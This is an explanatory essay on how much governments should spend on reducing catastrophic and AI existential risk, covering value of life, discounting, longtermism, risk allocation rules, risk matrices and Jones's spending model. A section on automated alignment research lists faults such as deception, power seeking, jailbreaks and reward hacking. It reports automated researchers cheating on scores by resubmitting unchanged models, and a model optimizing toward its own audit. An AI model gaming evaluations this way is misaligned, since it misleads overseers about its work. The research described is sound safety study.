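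The evidence for the pandemic measures is better. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. The government can justify them without forecasting an unprecedented event, because pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, whereas AI has no such record.

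### Whether VSL works when everyone is at risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks to individuals. The EPA notes that its rules typically lower a person's chance of dying by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Reducing the risk of a global catastrophe may also change each person's risk by only a small amount, even though the catastrophe would be far larger than anything those rules address. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, each American's risk falls by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is well within the usual range.

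The package is also affordable, at about $1,200 per American. At $7 million a life, that reduction is worth about $3,850 to each American, or roughly $2,000 after discounting. In the favourable case, it is worth about $33,000 a person before discounting, or $131,000 for a family of four, an amount many families would struggle to pay even over a decade.

Multiplying the value of a life by the change in risk doesn't work for larger reductions. At $11.8 million a life, removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1.18 million to each person, which is more than most people have. People can't pay more than they own and expect to earn, so the amount they will pay for each extra percentage point of risk reduction must fall as the total reduction grows. Multiplying $14.2 million by the whole US population gives about $4,700 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. Americans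 couldn't pay that sum, so it can't be what they would be willing to pay to avoid extinction. Asking how much money people would take to accept certain death wouldn't produce a usable figure either, since most would refuse any amount.

An analyst can use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to value a small cut in the chance of an enormous catastrophe, but not to value the catastrophe itself. Economists such as Charles Jones who use VSL to calculate how much to spend in total on reducing AI risk also have to account for people's limited incomes.

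The other difficulty is that everyone may die together. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects family, savings and country to survive a fatal accident, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit the savings. People might pay more to reduce a risk of extinction than an equal risk to themselves alone, because they care about others' survival. EPA cites many studies in which people offered more for a safety measure when it also protected others. The EPA Science Advisory Board recommended that the agency count willingness to pay for both public and private risk reductions, without distinguishing between them.

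Shulman and Thornley argue for a higher VSL on different grounds. The EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than on preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. It is hard to say how much higher the value should be, and wage studies can't help, because employers don't offer extra pay for a risk that everyone will die.

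Even so, the probability of an AI catastrophe is a larger source of uncertainty in the calculation than VSL. Estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of more than 100, while agencies' central VSL figures differ by much less than a factor of two.

### What discounting does

Analysts discount by dividing a future benefit by a factor that grows every year:

present value = B ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

B is the benefit, d is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the White House budget office told agencies in its 2003 guidance to calculate present values using discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

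| Benefit of $100 arriving in | Value today at 3% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $74 | $51 |
| 50 years | $23 | $3.40 |
| 100 years | $5.20 | $0.12 |

Over ten years, the choice of discount rate affects the result but doesn't determine it. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit is $646 billion at 7% and would be $945 billion at 3%. Over centuries, the result depends almost entirely on the rate. At 3%, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

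Economists give two main reasons for discounting in government accounts. Money not spent now could earn a return elsewhere, and people tend to prefer benefits sooner. The second, called pure time preference, is the more controversial of the two when the benefits are lives. Many philosophers can't see why a death should matter less just because it happens later. They more readily accept discounting for uncertainty, since a benefit planned for the distant future may never arrive.

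### Adding future generations

Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers a single decade and leaves out almost everyone who would be born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference was enormous, because only the second war would prevent all future lives. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and other longtermists (people especially concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well) have used this reasoning to argue that preventing existential catastrophe should be a much higher priority.

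Counting future generations greatly increases the estimated loss from extinction. Suppose that humanity could survive for another million years, with 10 billion people born every century. Extinction now would prevent 100 trillion lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 would save about 8 million expected lives among people alive today and 100 billion among future people. Even a cut of one in a billion would save 100,000 expected lives, worth $700 billion at $7 million each without discounting. A government that used these figures could justify spending more on a one-in-a-billion reduction than Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs.

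Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". They warn longtermists against counting future people in a measure's benefits and then applying governments' ordinary spending thresholds, and they cite Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) as an example. A government that followed the argument consistently might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with very small risks, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, and Shulman and Thornley think that voters would remove it. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

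A longtermist can reply that an unpopular policy may still be right. Shulman and Thornley's objection is about what a democracy can adopt and maintain, and it doesn't show that future lives lack value. Voters' views can also change. In surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

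Shulman and Thornley would include these views in the calculation by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral causes. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. US agencies have already counted moral concern this way. The Department of Justice once included what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

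They also argue that a government would lose little safety by spending only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, because extra spending reduces risk by less and less. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either the chance of an outbreak or the chance that it becomes a catastrophe would remove 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other afterwards would remove only 0.25.

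For AI, this reply works only if affordable measures can remove most of the risk. If only holding back AI development for many years could reduce the main danger, a policy based on present people's willingness to pay might do much less than longtermists want.

### When surviving one danger leads to another

David Thorstad, a philosopher, gives future people full weight and still finds that preventing extinction may be worth much less than longtermists think. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

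V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, the future is worth four centuries of human life on average, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries. People who think extinction is likely should therefore put a lower value on the future it would destroy.

In Thorstad's model, halving the risk for this century only is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving the larger risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter because the risk in later centuries is also higher. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth more when the continuing risk is low. One point is worth 0.05 centuries if the continuing risk is 20%, and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%.

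Thorstad also models later centuries as more valuable, for example because more people live in them. If each century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%. Growth raises the value of survival in both cases, but a high continuing risk still removes most of it. Continuing risk works like a discount rate, even for people who reject pure time preference. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to discounting by about 0.22% a year.

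Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
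|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, and a long life ahead afterwards, has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the same danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and Thorstad thinks they would do better to enjoy the time they had.

He doubts that the period of danger will be both short and followed by very low risk. Growing wisdom might make people more careful, but he sees no evidence that it would reduce risk as much as longtermists need. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technologies could create new dangers. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall.

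*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nobody should be so confident about the long-run risk. It points out that a constant risk could be far below 0.1% a year, and that uncertainty about the rate raises the value of survival. In Thorstad's own model, someone who is 99% sure that risk after this century will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance that it will be 0.1% per century, should value the future at about 12 centuries instead of four. If they thought the two rates equally likely, they should value it at about 400 centuries. Thorstad can answer that giving even odds to such a steep fall in risk requires a better argument than the ones he examined.

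AI could supply that argument, but Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote. One possibility he mentions is that advanced AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, another reply, argues that leaving AI out "puts a big asterisk" on his case. A capable and well-controlled AI system might end the dangerous period within decades, which would make surviving those decades extremely valuable. But AI could also keep risk high by making weapons easier to build, so the replies would need an argument that safety is more likely.

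Thorstad's objection barely affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because they count lives saved within ten years. He accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today.

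## Dividing effort among risks

A government or an AI developer with a fixed safety budget has to decide how to divide it among risks. Under the plainest reading of the Asilomar principle, a risk with ten times the expected loss should get ten times the money. Nate Soares objected, according to Conn, that attention should instead be proportional to its "expected usefulness".

### The marginal rule

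Suppose risk A has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths and risk B has an expected loss of 100. Spending $10 million on A would cut its expected loss by 0.5%, averting 5 expected deaths. Spending it on B would cut B's by 20%, averting 20. The first $10 million should therefore go to B, even though A's expected loss is ten times larger.

A planner can divide a whole budget by asking where each further dollar would avert the most expected loss. Money usually achieves less as more of it goes to the same risk, so the answer changes as spending grows. When the budget runs out, the last dollar spent on each risk should avert the same expected loss:

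m_A(x_A) = m_B(x_B)

Here x_A is the amount the planner has spent on A, and m_A(x_A) is the expected loss that one more dollar on A would avert. If the two sides differed, the planner could avert more loss by moving a dollar from the risk with the lower value to the one with the higher value. A risk gets nothing if even its first dollar would avert less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

Suppose returns diminish, with each further $10 million removing the same percentage of the remaining loss. The first $10 million spent on B averts 20 deaths, the second 16 and the seventh about 5.2. The eighth would avert only 4.2, while the first $10 million spent on A would avert 5, so the planner should switch to A after spending $70 million on B. The table compares this rule with proportional spending for a budget of $110 million.

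| Rule | Spent on A | Spent on B | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected loss | $100 million | $10 million | 69 |
| Equal return on the last dollar | $40 million | $70 million | 99 |

With a larger budget, most of the money still goes to the larger risk. Returns on A fall so slowly that the planner would put $360 million into it before spending any more on B. Soares's objection therefore matters most when money is scarce.

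People who compare global problems often ask how neglected each one is. Neglect matters because funders tend to pay for the most effective measures first. If others had already spent $70 million on B, a new donor's $10 million would do more good on A. A planner who knows what the next dollar would achieve has already accounted for neglect and shouldn't count it again. For a planner without that figure, neglect is a useful but unreliable clue, since people may have left a problem alone because they tried and made no progress.

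Returns can also rise before they fall. A new research field may need a dozen trained people and some shared tools before it produces anything useful, so the first dollar spent on it may look wasted. In that case the planner has to compare whole programmes rather than individual dollars.

Some measures reduce several risks at once, and a planner should add up everything they avert. Suppose a third option for the $10 million would cut A by 0.3% and B by 18%. It would avert 3 deaths from A and 18 from B, or 21 in total, so it beats both specialised options even though each does better on its own risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this approach to emergencies. The government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams because many different disasters disrupt essential services and harm people's health in similar ways. If a measure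 makes another risk worse, the planner should subtract the extra loss.

The marginal rule can leave a very large risk with little money if nobody knows how to reduce it. That may be unavoidable for a natural hazard, but AI developers create the risk they are trying to reduce. Soares mentioned a separate claim, not stated in the Asilomar principle, that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible. A developer who can't find a way to make a system safe can decline to build it. The comparison should include that option and the benefits the developer would give up.

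### Projects too large to judge one at a time

The marginal rule works well when each measure is small compared with the economy. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) examined measures so expensive that paying for one changes whether the next is worthwhile. They showed that it can be right to avert only some of several catastrophes, even when averting each one would be worth the cost on its own.

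In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen on a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption (what people can spend on goods and services) on that date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and on that date. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare, ignoring discounting, as:

welfare = −1/C₀ − 1/C_T

C₀ is consumption today and C_T is consumption on the future date, both as fractions of what people could consume with no catastrophes and no costs. Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. The formula gives heavy weight to very low consumption because losing a dollar hurts more when people have few left.

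| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 42.25% | 42.25% | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, so averting either one alone is worthwhile at a cost of 35%. But averting both is worse than averting only one. Once society has averted the first, the future looks less bleak, and people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

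The other catastrophe also raises the value of averting the first. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay at most 33% to avert it. An analyst who studies AI risk in isolation could therefore undervalue protection against it, because the threat of pandemics and nuclear war can raise that value. The analyst could also overvalue it by ignoring that society may pay to prevent those catastrophes too.

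Martin and Pindyck's full model lets catastrophes arrive at random and more than once. Consumption grows steadily, and each catastrophe permanently cuts it by a random percentage. For each type, w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to eliminate it, and τ is the share that eliminating it would actually cost. With the same attitude to risk as in the first example, they convert these shares into a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

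B = w ÷ (1 − w)

K = τ ÷ (1 − τ)

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes to avert that gives the highest value of:

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

The benefits add, but the costs multiply because each project takes a share of the consumption left after paying for the others. In one example, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which gives a V of 1.33. Averting all three raises V to 1.37, but averting only the second and third raises it to 1.41. A government that started with the best single project and worked down the list would miss the best combination.

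Martin and Pindyck also estimated the costs and benefits of averting seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They did not include AI. The total benefit of averting all seven exceeded the total cost, but averting all seven was not the best choice at either of the two levels of risk aversion in their main comparison. At the lower level, the best choice left out climate change and earthquakes. At the higher level, it included averting a climate catastrophe, which they assumed was unlikely but severe, and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They described the estimates as speculative.

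The marginal rule still applies in a modified form. When governments can choose how far to reduce each risk, and each further reduction costs more than the last, the ratio of extra benefit to extra cost should be the same for every risk. But that ratio must be higher when society is already paying for a lot of protection.

Current proposals for AI safety spending are too small for this to matter much on their own. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost about $40 billion a year, well under 1% of American consumption. But many small projects can together have the same effect as a few large ones. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces many identical small catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, yet society should stop after averting about 17. A long halt to AI development might also cost enough on its own to affect which other protections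 society can afford.

The result depends on how economists model costs and people's attitude to risk. If an extra dollar loses value more slowly as people get richer (log utility), each project can be judged alone. The same is true if both costs and benefits change the economy's growth rate instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck considered this a less reasonable way to model costs. Their model also fits extinction poorly, because consumption in it resumes growing after every catastrophe.

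### Risk matrices and national registers

Emergency planners rarely know what the next dollar would achieve, so many use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and officials score each one from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact.

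| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years. For malicious acts they use two years, because those threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across areas such as human welfare, the economy and security. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), local planners use the same likelihood bands and rate each risk as low, moderate, severe or critical.

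A common way to rank risks on such a grid is to multiply the two scores, but this can place one risk above another that has a larger expected loss. Suppose one hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people over the next five years, and another has a 50% chance of killing 50. On the UK scale, the first scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so its product is 5. The second scores 5 for likelihood, and even if planners rate 50 deaths as only a limited impact (2), its product is 10. The second hazard ranks higher, although its expected loss is 25 deaths and the first's is 1,000.

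Part of the problem is that the top impact band has no upper limit. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that officials associated a catastrophic impact with more than 1,000 deaths in the 2023 edition, so a million deaths would score no higher than 2,000. A 6% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 24% chance of 2 million would share a square on the grid, although the second has an expected loss 4,000 times as large.

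Even with more impact bands, multiplying the scores would put the two risks in the wrong order. Each boundary on the UK likelihood scale is five times the one before. If the impact scale continued upwards from 1,000 deaths in the same way, a million deaths would score 9, and the products would be 9 and 10. Adding the scores would give 10 and 7, which is the right order, because moving up one band on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about five. But adding fails for events with no consequences, the problem Mamuji and Etkin found in US states' rankings, because a scale whose boundaries rise by a constant multiple has no band for zero.

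Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made the general case against the method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give risks of very different sizes the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when more frequent hazards are less severe. Catastrophic risks tend to fit that pattern, since the worst disasters are usually rare.

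Cox also argued that planners can't allocate money well using the ratings alone. A matrix doesn't show what a measure would cost or how much it would help, so even a perfect ranking by expected loss would put A above B in the example at the start of this section.

A matrix is still useful because officials from different departments have to score floods, cyberattacks and pandemics on common scales, which lets other people compare and challenge their judgements. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how groups of experts reviewed the impact scores for an earlier edition, looking for uncertainty and inconsistent scoring. Broad bands also suit weak evidence, since an expert may be able to defend a likelihood of 5–25% but not a precise figure of 12%.

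In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, officials describe the register as a planning tool that helps professionals prepare, rather than as a forecast. A hospital deciding whether it needs a plan for a long power cut needs a scenario detailed enough to plan for, which the register provides, but not the exact probability. A finance ministry dividing money between power cuts and pandemics also needs to know the cost and likely effect of each measure.

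Product-safety engineers often take that further step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management can help organisations allocate resources by ranking their efforts to reduce risk. Ranking the efforts is closer to the marginal rule than ranking the dangers.

The UK register is also limited for AI catastrophes because officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This keeps plans realistic, but it can remove the outcomes that contribute most to expected loss. Under an older version of the government's method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally included an event only if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year.

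The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that develops over years, and assesses it by a separate method. Officials must still consider how AI could make sudden events worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. But AI as a whole has no position on the grid, so readers can't use the grid to compare the danger from AI with that from a pandemic.

### What AI safety work achieves

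Applying the marginal rule to AI requires an estimate of how much the next dollar of safety work would lower the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. The Delphi experts estimated the effect of pragmatic mitigations but not their cost, and economists who model AI risk have to assume how productive safety work is. There is better evidence on the narrower question of how cheaply researchers can correct known faults in AI models.

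Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could do this work themselves. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, an AI developer, and the team built its automated researchers from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. They chose ten faults, each of which researchers can already measure with benchmarks (standard tests):

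| Fault | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model has internally marked as false, under pressure |
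| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, AI agents first surveyed published methods. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring system approved the code, the researcher trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the model, and the researchers could see each other's results before trying again. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or copy answers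 from a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Results on three to five benchmarks for each fault were combined using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one of them showed no improvement. Methods were also rejected if they significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

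The automated researchers improved the scores for all ten faults. Models trained with their leading methods also scored better than the untrained models on a benchmark the researchers had never seen, and selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases, the methods reduced the fault in longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. These results make it less likely that the models had only learned to pass particular tests. When the automated researchers worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

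For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated search took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in language model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours. The $128 excludes the cost of the graphics chips and of the agents that surveyed the literature and monitored the work.

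Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods for each fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas. The evidence better supports the claim that automated researchers can search through many methods with few resources than the claim that they are better researchers than people.

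In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, close to the released version's 72%. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the model's score on that audit, so the comparison probably makes the model look better than it is.

These gains aren't yet a measured fall in catastrophe risk. To get from one to the other, an analyst would have to estimate:

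expected loss averted per dollar = (improvement per dollar) × (expected loss averted per unit of improvement)

Chen and colleagues provide evidence on the first term, but they describe their tests as "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use, and they didn't check whether the gains would last after extensive further training on other tasks. The second term also differs between faults, which an average over all ten can't show. Correcting a model that invents facts may prevent many everyday errors but hardly affect the chance of extinction, while correcting one that deceives its operators might matter much more.

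The most dangerous faults may have no benchmarks. Some might first appear in more capable models, and others only when a system works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers need a benchmark to improve against, and that slow experiments would allow far fewer attempts. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities. The low cost of correcting the ten measured faults is therefore a poor guide to the cost of correcting the rest.

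Safety research can increase risk if people trust it too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. If a correction halves the chance of failure in each high-stakes use of a system, but the developer feels safe enough to allow three times as many such uses, the expected number of failures rises by half.

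Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by using tests fixed in advance instead of relying on people to judge the research. They also searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, mostly automated researchers resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method. These precautions work only for faults that someone already knows how to test for. If automated researchers have made those faults cheap to correct, additional money may do more good if spent on tests of dangerous behaviour that nobody can yet measure.

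## How much to spend in total

To decide how much to spend on safety, a government has to compare it with everything else people could do with the money. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, made this comparison for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones concluded that the country could justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) on reducing AI risk every year for a decade. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion.

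Jones presented the equations and detailed results in a version dated March 2025. The abstract of the chapter Jones published later that year keeps the 1% conclusion, and Gilson repeats the main simulation results.

### Consumption against survival

Jones models one typical person who stands for the whole country. The person has an income, y, and splits it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. A single existential risk arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. It kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise:

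u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from consumption, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, a small change in either direction makes no difference. Economists call the equation for that point the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk from spending that dollar on mitigation, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. This is the marginal rule for dividing money between two risks, with consumption in place of the second risk.

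Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives spending relative to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the condition becomes:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thought it plausible that η is at least 0.01, in which case 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The second factor is the risk itself, for which he used 1% over two decades. The third is the value of life in years of consumption. Jones valued a life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, and average American consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so the ratio is about 180. Multiplying the three gives:

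s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal". The figure is rough because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises.

### The full model and its results

To get more exact answers, Jones had to assume how quickly money reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

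With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so even unlimited spending would leave (1 − φ)δ₀. N people each spend x, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. To set α, Jones asked what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP on mitigation. If the period lasts T years, then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is roughly ξT when ξ is small.

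| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no mitigation | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| V ÷ u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
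| θ | How fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year | Fixed |
| W_F | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

Jones explained in slides from August 2025 that, in the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%. A θ of 2 means an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Each further cut in consumption therefore hurts more than the last, which limits how much people will spend on safety.

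With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
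| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

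The best level of spending falls if mitigation is less effective, because each dollar achieves less. It also falls if mitigation is much more effective, because a smaller sum is then enough. The last row adds future people, but only as many as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the average American's remaining life. This triples the value at stake and nearly doubles the best level of spending.

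Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five parameters at random from the ranges in the first table. He repeated them with modest concern for future people, and then with an initial risk between 0% and 10%.

| Simulations | Average best spending | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% of GDP is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Modest concern for future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
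| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the main runs give an optimal budget between zero and 1% of GDP, so changing a few assumptions can move the result from a budget larger than the military's to no budget at all. The 65.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that the country should spend at least 1%. A sceptic who drew the risk from 0% to 0.2% would get far more runs with no spending.

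A government that doesn't know which run matches reality has to choose one amount. It should choose the amount that does best on average across all the runs. That amount could be higher or lower than 8.1%, the average of the best amounts for each run.

### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In terms of the first-order condition, that happens when:

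u′(y) > −δ′(0) × β × V

At zero spending, each extra unit of spending lowers the risk by αNφδ₀. Substituting this and dividing both sides by u′(y) gives:

1 > αN × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(y)

Since αN is roughly ξT, Jones simplifies the condition to:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP (willingness to pay) is what people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, as a share of GDP. Jones starts with a 40-year-old American who has 40 years left to live. The risk arrives in ten years, when this person will have 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. The left side of the condition is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

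If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, WTP falls to 6% of GDP and the left side falls to 0.3, so the country should spend nothing. The country should also spend nothing if φ or ξ is five times smaller, because the left side then falls to 0.6.

Under the baseline model, the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% risk would justify no spending, even if all of it fell within the next decade. The concerned group's 20% would justify an enormous programme. The two groups could agree on a cheap safeguard, but not on a budget that large.

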